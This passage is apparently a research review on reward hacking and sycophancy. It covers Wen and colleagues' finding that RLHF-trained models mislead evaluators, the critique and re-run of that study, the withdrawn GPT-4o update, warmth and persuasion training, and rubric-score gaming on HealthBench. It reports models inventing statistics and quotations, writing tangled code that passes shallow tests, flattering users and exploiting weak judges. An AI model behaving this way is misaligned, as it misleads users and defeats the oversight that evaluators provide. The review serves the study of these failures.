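The reading questions came from QuALITY, a set of passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Each question had four answers, and the researchers kept the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose between them and write an argument for its choice. The programming problems came from the APPS collection. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, 34 on average.

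Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, Llama-2-7B learned to imitate 531 sample answers with arguments, and Deepseek-Coder-7B learned from about 2,100 sample programs.

Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading questions. The task-specific model was trained on 8,525 human verdicts on arguments about such questions. The general model was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, which are closer to the preference data that developers commonly use.

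The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they watched how their evaluators checked code. The evaluators wrote 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The researchers therefore gave a program the full training reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as closely as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

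For the final judgements, the researchers hired 35 freelancers for the reading questions, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 engineering and computing students for the programs. They had used a trial round to remove careless evaluators and people who simply agreed with the model. The readers had three minutes with the passage, the question and the model's argument. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from a model before or after training.

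### What the evaluators accepted

Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely changed. The table also gives the false positive rate and the evaluators' overall error rate, which also counts correct answers they rejected.

| Setting | Change in approval | False positive rate | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
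| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from the trained model failing on a different set of questions. There were only about 100 such questions in each setting, which makes the exact figures rough, but chance would rarely produce increases this large.

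The evaluators didn't become careless either. The readers used their full three minutes with both models, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The result wasn't due to a few gullible people, since error rates rose for 71 and 76 per cent of the readers under the two rewards and for nine of the ten programmers. With so few programmers, though, their average increase only just reached statistical significance.

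### How the wrong answers changed

The evaluators' written comments help explain why they accepted more errors. Both the original and the trained reading models invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing. One question was about what would happen if money were redirected towards open-access journals. The original model's argument for the wrong answer relied on general remarks about publishers' costs, while the trained model's argument for the same answer included economic statistics and what looked like quotations from the passage. One evaluator agreed with the trained model's answer, citing the statistics.

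The trained model also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which made checking harder. Its arguments were also more consistent. The original model sometimes argued for one option and then chose the other, and evaluators noticed the contradiction. After training, the model's reasoning more often supported its wrong conclusion, and its mistakes about cause and effect were subtler.

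The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed all the tests the evaluators thought of. In one example, its program passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3 per cent. Yet the trained model's program passed every test an evaluator wrote, and the original model's program failed the first one.

The trained model's code was also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on tests. It contained fewer of the mistakes people look for first. One problem asked whether a cinema clerk with no money in the till could give change to everyone in a queue. The original model's program looked up earlier customers without checking that there were any, and evaluators saw the error at once. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it avoided that error and passed five tests.

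Only some of these behaviors are a matter of manner. Invented statistics and a smooth argument make a wrong answer look better, and tangled code hides a fault. But whether a program passes the evaluators' tests depends on what it does, so part of the rise on the programming task reflects errors that were harder to find.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the bad programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On the model trained with the two-test reward, it did little better than guessing. They concluded that misleading behaviour that emerges by accident may differ from behaviour that is trained in deliberately. A simpler possibility is that nothing in the model's internal activity marked its programs as wrong, so the probe had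 nothing to find. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) committed in advance to citing Wen's failed probe if one of its own experiments found no effect.

### Rewarding true correctness

To test whether the flawed rewards had caused the problem, Wen and colleagues trained more models on true correctness. They rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right option and the programming model only for passing all the tests. Evaluators judged the models' answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased far less than it had with the flawed rewards. Approval rose only slightly or fell.

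For the reading questions, this comparison changes two things, because the new reward was accurate but also ignored the argument. The model had no reason to argue well, so its explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. The lower false positive rate may therefore come partly from worse writing. The programming comparison is easier to interpret because the only change was from two tests to the full set. Evaluators became more confident in that comparison, and their confidence matched the programs' correctness better.

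A developer who compared the reading models by approval alone would have chosen one trained on flawed rewards, even though the model trained on true correctness gave more right answers.

### The missing stories

Two of the three settings have since come under serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to extend the study, and they report their findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR blog track, 2026). Using the study's code and the general reward, they reproduced the basic training result, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter in about 98 per cent of answers, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B 88.5 per cent of the time. A model that always chooses the same letter will be right about half the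 time if the correct answers are evenly divided.

One possible reason is that the code cut the input to 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average story. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to settle the question. It judged that 88.6 per cent of the shortened training stories and 86.4 per cent of the shortened validation stories did not. This is one model's judgement, but GPT-4o answered more than 90 per cent of the questions correctly when it had the full story.

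The reward models had even less information. During reinforcement learning, they received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story. The task-specific reward model had also learned from human verdicts without the stories, so it could distinguish invented quotations from real ones only by how plausible they sounded. This is an extreme case of the hidden errors that the theory of partly informed raters describes.

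The evaluators in the final study did have the story, so the critique doesn't overturn the finding that people accepted more of the trained model's errors, but it does dispute the cause. Wen and colleagues presented their method as standard preference training, and other researchers valued the study because nobody appeared to have set the model up to mislead. If the model couldn't see most of the evidence during training, and its answers were rewarded without being checked against any of it, it is much less surprising that the model became more persuasive.

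Chandna and colleagues say that the paper doesn't mention these choices. That is slightly too strong, because an appendix table lists what the reward models received and the story isn't included. But the table also omits the story from the language model's inputs, although the code supplied part of it, so readers could not have worked out from the table what each model actually received.

The reading model did improve when Wen and colleagues trained it on whether its answers were actually correct. If it saw the same shortened stories in that experiment, it must have learned something from them or from clues in the wording of the options. The shortened stories would then have made correct answers hard but not impossible to learn, and a large part of the problem would have been that the reward did not identify correct answers.

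### Training again with the full text

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, making three changes. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2, which accepts at most 4,096 tokens, with Llama-3.1-8B, which accepts about 128,000. They also rewrote the prompts so that the language model reasoned before answering and the reward model had new instructions for judging the answer.

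They ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one change and keeps the rest, because the new model and prompts might have caused any improvement. It kept the new model and prompts but went back to giving the language model shortened stories and the reward model no story.

| Training | Text available | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with Llama 2 | Start of the story for the model, none for the reward | About 52% before, 50% after |
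| Ablation, with Llama 3.1 and new prompts | The same | Little better than chance after training |
| Full re-run, with Llama 3.1 and new prompts | Whole story for both | 49% before, 72% after |

The last two rows differ only in the text available, so the missing stories explain why the model in the ablation learned so little. With the whole story, the new model could find the right answer, and the reward model could recognise it. The new model's answers also became fairly evenly split between A and B.

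The size of the gain is less certain. A training curve in the same article rises from 36 to 70 per cent. Guessing between two options would score about 50 per cent, so the low starting point suggests that unfinished answers counted as wrong. The model did leave more answers unfinished early in training, while it was learning the new format. Some of the improvement may come from learning to finish its answers, though this can't explain a score well above 50 per cent.

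The ablation doesn't support Chandna and colleagues' claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls. The reward hacking had already disappeared in the ablation, where the text was still missing, so either the new model or the new prompts must have removed it. They didn't test these two changes separately. They argue that the original result is fragile in either case, because it would fail to carry over to a newer model or to slightly more realistic prompts.

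That argument has some force, but their definition leaves out much of what Wen and colleagues found. Accuracy in the original training fell by only about two points, from a level already close to chance. The important finding was that people approved more of the model's answers even though it was not right more often. If the reward in the ablation rose while accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, the wrong answers could still have become more convincing, but testing this would have required human evaluators.

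The new prompts may also have given the reward model some indirect evidence. They described a checker that marks whether each quotation appears word for word in the story, and instructed the reward model not to trust unverified quotations and to give wrong answers a low score. If the checker was still running in the ablation, the reward model could penalise invented quotations without seeing the story. That would remove one of the tactics that had fooled Wen's evaluators, and could explain why the reward hacking disappeared before the stories were restored.

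### What the re-run did not test

The re-run covered only one of the three settings. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain with the task-specific reward, but they point out that this reward model was never given the stories, and they see no reason it would avoid the problem. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and they say their academic budget limited what they could try.

They also had no human evaluators. They respond that a model must exploit its reward before it can learn to exploit people, so there is little to worry about if reward and accuracy keep rising together. This is reasonable for overall accuracy, but it doesn't settle whether the 28 per cent of answers that were still wrong had become more persuasive.

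Suppose that people's false positive rate rose in the re-run as it did in Wen's study with the general reward, from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent. Before training, 51 of every 100 answers in the re-run were wrong, and people would accept about 24 of them. After training, 28 would be wrong, and people would accept about 20. In the original study, the same rates give a rise from about 22 to 35 accepted errors per 100 answers. By this rough calculation, the model with the full text would leave people with slightly fewer false beliefs even if its remaining errors became much more convincing.

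The programming result has held up best. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code truncated 30 to 35 per cent of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit might have pushed the model towards dense code, which would partly explain why evaluators found it hard to read. But most descriptions were complete, and Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. They did not retrain the programming model to check.

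However, the programming setting is also the least like ordinary preference training, because its reward came from two tests that the researchers chose to imitate evaluators' habits, not from a model fitted to ratings. It is good evidence that a model can learn to pass a shallow check and that people who check the same way will then accept its errors. It is weaker evidence about how often reward models learned from human preferences have that effect. The general reward for reading questions was a better test of this, and its result is the one that the re-run reversed.

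### Whether the missing text was a fault

Wen and colleagues replied in an online version of the critique by Chandna and colleagues. They said the flaws in the reward were deliberate, because the study was meant to show what happens under flawed supervision. People with limited time can't check every answer against a long article, and a reward model without the article imitates that limitation. They also compared their work to earlier studies in which human judges decided questions about stories they could not read.

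Their point about time is fair. At an ordinary reading speed, a 3,700-word story takes about 15 minutes, and their own evaluators had three. But someone with three minutes can still search for a quotation or read the relevant paragraph, which the reward model couldn't do. As Chandna and colleagues reply, the judges in the earlier research also had other help, including a tool that verified quotations and, in some versions, a second debater who argued for the opposite answer.

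Wen and colleagues also defend the shortened stories in their reply. They say that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts even if the largest developers can. That may be true, but a developer who cuts long inputs would usually try to avoid questions that can't be answered from what remains, and the great majority of questions in this experiment could not be answered that way.

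The two sides also disagree about the word "unintended". Wen and colleagues had contrasted their study with research that produces misleading models on purpose, through prompts, training examples or rewards designed to be exploited. They still call their own results unintended because they never prompted the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so. They argue that a flawed reward doesn't make the resulting behaviour intentional, since nearly every reward has flaws. But they accept that intention is a matter of degree and that others may draw the line elsewhere.

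Both positions can be right because they concern different claims. Nobody has shown that the researchers meant the model to mislead people. But the reply also calls the study a model organism, meaning a model that researchers build to exhibit a fault so that they can study it. A model organism can show that a fault is possible and how it works, but not that ordinary training produces it. Many readers took the paper as evidence that ordinary training does produce the fault. *The Policy Cliff*, written before the critique appeared, describes the gap between approval and correctness as inherent in standard RLHF.

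The study is still influential. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, from November 2026, calls it the earlier result closest to its own. No later study appears to have repeated the human evaluation with the full text, so nobody knows whether the corrected model would have misled Wen's evaluators.

### When the judge can see everything

The original study and the re-run come close to comparing a reward model that has the evidence with one that doesn't. When the reward model didn't have the story, answers earned nothing extra for being true, and the language model could gain only by arguing better. When the reward model had the story, accuracy rose by more than 20 points. But two later experiments show that a judge may not use the evidence it has.

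Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model, the judge, read each problem and the full solution, and its verdict was the reward. The trained model's accuracy first rose to about 73 per cent, then fell while its reward kept rising and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge could solve only about two-thirds of these problems itself. An otherwise similar model reached 77 per cent accuracy when the researchers rewarded it for matching the known answers.

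The judge in the other experiment was able to solve the problems. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had small Qwen models answer school mathematics questions and then judge their own answers without an answer key. Zhou restricted the models' step-by-step reasoning to keep accuracy low. In the main experiment, training on these judgements raised the share of answers that the judge accepted from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. When Zhou instead rewarded the model for matching the correct answer, as Wen and colleagues had done in their comparison, the judge's acceptance rate stayed about the same and accuracy rose slightly.

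The new errors also misled judges that had played no part in the training. A Gemma judge accepted 76 per cent of the wrong answers the model gave before training and 92 per cent of those it gave afterwards, while a Llama judge's acceptance rate rose from 48 to 57 per cent. Wen and colleagues' argument depends on this kind of transfer, in which errors that earn a high training reward also convince other judges. However, Zhou's judges were all language models and may share weaknesses that people don't have.

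The original judge could have caught nearly all of these errors. It solved 93 per cent of the problems on its own, but it tended to accept a plausible answer when shown one. When Zhou made it write down its own answer first, it accepted only about 1 per cent of the wrong answers.

When Zhou repeated the training with a Gemma model, the judge's acceptance rate rose sharply in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. The effect was also much smaller when the model was already accurate. When the Qwen models could reason step by step and got 76 to 88 per cent of answers right, the judge's acceptance rate exceeded their accuracy by only 9 to 13 points, compared with 74 in the main experiment.

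## Models trained for approval, warmth or persuasion

The models in these experiments were never released to the public, but ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when an OpenAI update in April 2025 made one of its models, GPT-4o, flatter them. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published a detailed account of what had gone wrong, but did not report whether the model had become less accurate. Other researchers have deliberately trained models to sound warm or to persuade people, and found that accuracy usually fell. They disagree about why.

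### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

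In an invented example, an honest answer beats a flattering one by 1 point on the primary signal, but the flattering answer wins by 0.6 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If OpenAI only adds these ratings, the honest answer still leads by 0.4. If it only halves the weight of the primary signal, the honest answer leads by 0.5. If it does both, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 and training starts to favour it.

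OpenAI completed the release of its GPT‑4o update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model complimented people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision.

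The trial with users was very unlikely to expose the problem. OpenAI judged the model by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by which of two answers they preferred and by how much they used the model. Training had also rewarded thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in the trial.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed the thumbs data and kept the other changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that data contributed. The incident is good evidence that users' approval can rise while a widely used model gets worse. It doesn't show that the model made more factual errors, because OpenAI published no measure of factual accuracy.

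### Feedback from users and from paid annotators

Paid annotators, like the contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT, usually judge answers to other people's questions. They follow written instructions, and a developer can give them more time or reference material. Users rate answers to their own questions, without instructions and only when they choose to.

Users can report some things that annotators don't know, such as whether the suggested code crashed or the advice suited their circumstances. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence that an answer is true, because the person who asked often doesn't know the answer.

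Users also have more at stake than outside raters. Someone angry with their boss who wants to resign on the spot may reward encouragement that an outsider would mark down. This would be consistent with the Chatbot Arena results, where voters favoured agreement with invalid moral claims.

OpenAI's account doesn't show that annotators would have prevented the problem. The company didn't compare the two kinds of feedback or say what made up its primary reward signal, so that signal may not have come from annotators. OpenAI planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which could capture their regret over bad advice, but only if they find out that the advice was bad.

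### Training models to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether changing a model's tone also changes its accuracy. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 answers in the voice of a close and supportive friend. They instructed GPT-4o to "preserve all factual details, technical accuracy, and core content without change" (instructions printed in an earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). They checked 50 of the rewritten answers by hand.

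The researchers then trained five models, ranging from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o itself, to imitate the rewrites. Before and after this training, they tested each model on general knowledge, common misconceptions, disinformation and medicine.

The warm models made more mistakes on every test. Error rates rose by 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge, 5.4 on disinformation, 8.4 on misconceptions and 8.6 on medicine. These are large increases, since the original models' error rates were between 4 and 35 per cent. The range of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract presumably describes the worst combinations of model and question, since the average increase was 7.4 points. When asked whether shop-bought vegetarian foods commonly contain hidden meat, one warm model wrote that it was glad the user had asked, then that many of these foods "can sometimes sneak in hidden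 meat ingredients".

The researchers also tested the questions with added sentences in which the user expressed a feeling, showed an attitude towards the model or gave a wrong answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
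| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness made no significant difference. The effect of sadness suggests that a warm model is least reliable when the user most wants comfort, but the researchers concede that users may rarely disclose something personal and ask a factual question in the same message.

The warmth training used imitation, without raters or a reward model, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when raters favour warmth. It does show that a model's tone and accuracy can be connected, so that training aimed at one also changes the other. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. People often soften the truth to be kind, so models may have learned from human writing that warmth and agreement go together. Or earlier preference training may have taught the models to put warmth ahead of correctness. The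 researchers tested neither explanation. They also didn't ask people whether they believed the warm models' mistakes, so the study doesn't show whether those mistakes were persuasive errors.

### Whether warmth caused the errors

Further training can damage a model, whatever the tone of the training data. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the five models on the same conversations, with the answers rewritten to be cold (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower.

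According to the earlier version of the paper, GPT-4o produced the cold answers by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If the warm rewriting had lost or distorted facts, the cold answers would probably have had the same faults, yet the cold models stayed accurate. The warm models also refused harmful requests at similar rates to the originals and did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

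A cold style might itself improve accuracy, for instance by discouraging digressions, and this could hide harm done by the training data. Ruling this out would have required training models on the original, unrewritten answers.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added that comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They used 15,870 conversations from the same source to train three versions of each of three models with about 8 billion parameters. The first version learned from the original answers, the second from warm rewrites, and the third from rewrites whose tone suited the question, such as direct for mathematics and warm for personal problems. The table gives the change in accuracy, averaged over the three models, on three tests that Ibrahim's group had also used.

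| Test | Original answers | Warm rewrites | Tone suited to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −7.0 points | −5.7 | −5.0 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | −7.0 | −6.7 | −8.0 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | −5.0 | −5.3 | −4.3 |

Training on the unaltered answers did as much harm as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the harm came from a mismatch between the long, casual conversations used for training and the single factual questions used for testing, rather than from warmth.

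That explains Shi and colleagues' results well, but it doesn't fully explain the earlier results from Ibrahim's group. Shi's group used about ten times as many conversations, and all their models were small. Ibrahim's group had found signs that small models suffer more from further training, but they also saw accuracy fall in much larger models. Shi's versions of the misconception and medical tests were also multiple-choice, while Ibrahim's models had to write an answer, which gives a friendly model more opportunity to agree with a mistake. A decisive test would add the unaltered answers to Ibrahim's original experiment.

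### Keeping warmth and accuracy together

Shi and colleagues also tried to train warm models without losing accuracy. They collected 4,803 questions on subjects closer to those in the tests and had GPT-4o answer them warmly. Models trained on these answers stayed within 3 points of their original accuracy on misconceptions, general knowledge and medicine.

This success came partly from easier conditions. The questions came largely from the training portions of the same kinds of test, so the models had been trained for them. The models also gained less warmth. On a five-point measure of empathy in counselling, the warm version of Llama gained only 0.14, compared with 0.81 after training on the casual conversations, and Qwen's score fell.

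A model can also keep its knowledge but become less likely to state it. On the MASK benchmark, which measures honesty under pressure, the warm models' scores fell by 9, 13 and 23 points. When the tone of the training answers varied to suit the question, scores fell by 6 and 8 points in two models and rose by 20 in the third.

Asking for moderate warmth worked better in one case. When Shi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to be caring and supportive, its empathy score rose from 3.7 to 4.2 out of 5 and its accuracy on the same three factual tests changed by less than a point, though its score on school mathematics fell from 91.5 to 87.8 per cent. The stronger instructions that Ibrahim's group had used, to act like the user's closest friend, lowered its general-knowledge score from 73 to 62 per cent. Some of that drop may be an artefact, because the test accepted only exact matches and could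 have marked correct answers wrong if they were worded differently.

The experiment closest to preference training had a less encouraging result. Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a small Qwen model mainly for empathy, with additional terms for length and response quality. The model became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty declined. They call this result preliminary because it comes from a single run with one model, and suggest that future rewards score empathy and correctness together.

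### Training models to persuade

Unlike these experiments, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) rewarded models for changing people's minds. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed political questions with one of 19 language models, covering 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

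A language model with access to web search checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and rated 81 per cent of them accurate. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

Further training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent. One method trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier stage. The other trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion, then used it to choose the reply with the largest predicted shift from at least 12 candidates at each turn. This second method is best-of-n selection that rewards opinion change instead of approval. It raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

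| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama models, replies chosen by the reward model | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Llama models, trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 compared with August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The reward model reduced accuracy slightly. Accuracy fell much more between the two versions of GPT-4o, but that drop is harder to interpret because OpenAI has not disclosed everything it changed. OpenAI released the later version about a month before the update it withdrew.

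Instructions had a clearer effect. The most successful prompt, which told models to provide facts and evidence, was 27 per cent more persuasive than one that only told them to be as persuasive as possible. With this prompt, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, against fewer than 10 with other prompts, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

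The researchers also identified the combinations of model, training and prompt that they expected to be most persuasive. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. They produced 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate, against averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0 per cent. A person therefore read six or seven inaccurate claims in one of these conversations, instead of about one in a typical conversation.

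### Whether the false claims did the persuading

These results may arise because persuasive models make more claims of every kind and get more of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues found more support for this explanation than for the alternative, that false claims persuade people better than true ones. In every study, once they accounted for the total number of claims, a larger number of false claims was not associated with a larger change of opinion.

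They also told one large Llama model to use made-up information. The model was not significantly more persuasive than when it was prompted to use ordinary facts, and its estimated effect was slightly lower. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of how false claims affect persuasion.

A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), gives stronger evidence that the number of claims matters. In it, language models persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims.

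When the researchers limited the models to the length and speed of human messages, the number of claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and the models lost their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. Slower, shorter messages differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that the claims made the difference. A confident tone is a less likely explanation. The models hedged less than the human persuaders, but they also used fewer intensifying words, and adjusting for such language did not reduce their advantage.

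The listeners' reactions did little to reward accuracy. Their sense that the other side had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026), a small experiment, found that assistants arguing for false answers were no less persuasive than those arguing for true ones. If people respond to the number of claims and can't tell which are false, a reward for persuasion will favour answers with more claims, even when the extra claims are unreliable. A rubric that gives credit for each point an answer includes could have the same effect.

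False claims appear to matter more when the conclusion is false. A model can find true arguments for either side of most political issues, but there is much less true evidence for a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Without any restriction, it raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against.

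In a further study, they instructed the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It then raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points, about two-thirds less than before, but still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against them. The share of plainly false claims in its arguments for the theories dropped from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent. The restricted model may also have argued less forcefully for the theories, and the two results come from separate groups of participants. Even so, the instruction removed most of the model's ability to mislead people while only slightly reducing its ability to correct them.

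## How rubric scores rise while answers get worse

In 2026, three groups trained models on rubric scores for medical questions and found that the scores rose while the answers got worse in other ways. This happened even though a rubric should make it harder for a model to earn reward through manner, because the judge model checks for particular content instead of forming a general impression. The groups disagree about the cause. One explanation is that rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes and rarely penalise errors or padding. Another is that the criteria are added up, so a model can make up for a missed decision with easier points.

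### How HealthBench scores an answer

All three groups tested their models on HealthBench, the set of clinical conversations that Gunjal and colleagues also used. OpenAI built HealthBench over a year with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to *TheraAgent* (2026). *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models generated most of the conversations and that the physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

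*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) lists five categories of criteria: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. Accuracy includes admitting uncertainty where the evidence is unclear, and completeness includes mentioning important risks and next steps. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). Criteria with negative points describe things an answer should avoid. They made up about 30 per cent of the criteria that *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used to grade Google's AI Overviews.

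The judge model is normally GPT-4.1, and the formula for the score is

score = sum of the points for all criteria met / sum of the positive points available

Suppose a conversation's rubric has three positive criteria, worth 10, 6 and 4 points, and a penalty of 8 points for recommending a dangerous dose. An answer that meets all three criteria but recommends the dangerous dose scores 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent. A safe answer that meets only the 10-point criterion scores 50 per cent.

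Style carries little weight in HealthBench scores. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) sorted the benchmark's criteria by what the judge has to check. About 49 per cent of the weight rewarded covering topics or stating facts, 19 per cent rewarded safety advice such as seeing a doctor, and 9 per cent rewarded style and communication. Only 8 per cent required the judge to verify that the answer's statements were correct, and another 15 per cent required the answer to leave out other unwanted content.

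HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria, which apply to many conversations and cover matters such as whether an emergency referral is clear. GPT-4.1, the judge, scored 0.71 for agreement with physicians' verdicts on these criteria, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the average physician scored 0.65. The judge is therefore about as reliable as a physician, but physicians often disagree. Only two physicians gave a verdict in 94 per cent of cases, so there was no majority when they disagreed.

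### Credit that stronger judges reject

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical prompts and separately on 19,800 scientific ones. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models. For each subject, they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Gunjal and colleagues had used the weak judge in their original work on rubric rewards.

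A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. On answers produced before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of scientific ones. The strong judge agreed with the panel on 92 per cent of both.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had just started to receive credit. The table shows how much of this new credit, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

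| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39% at first, rising to 65% | 63% at first, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The rise could occur without the model getting better at exploiting the weak judge, because the judge's random errors make up more of any new credit once the model has learned the criteria it can genuinely meet. But random errors wouldn't explain why the weak judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off and then fell slightly. HealthBench scores followed the panel's. The medical model trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4 per cent to 29.3 and then fell to 27.7, while the one trained with the strong judge reached 31.9 and stayed close to it.

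The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain 53,447 of these mistaken credits. In 36 per cent of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 35 per cent, the judge gave credit for something the answer left unsaid. In the remaining 29 per cent, the judge accepted a related idea, or just the right general topic, instead of a specific claim. For example, it might credit an answer for the correct bicarbonate dose because the answer discusses dosing at length. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

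The panel's verdicts can also be wrong. On a separate set of answers, its members scored about 80 out of 100 for agreement with medical and scientific experts, as did the strong judge. The weak judge scored about 75.

### When the judge applies the rubric correctly

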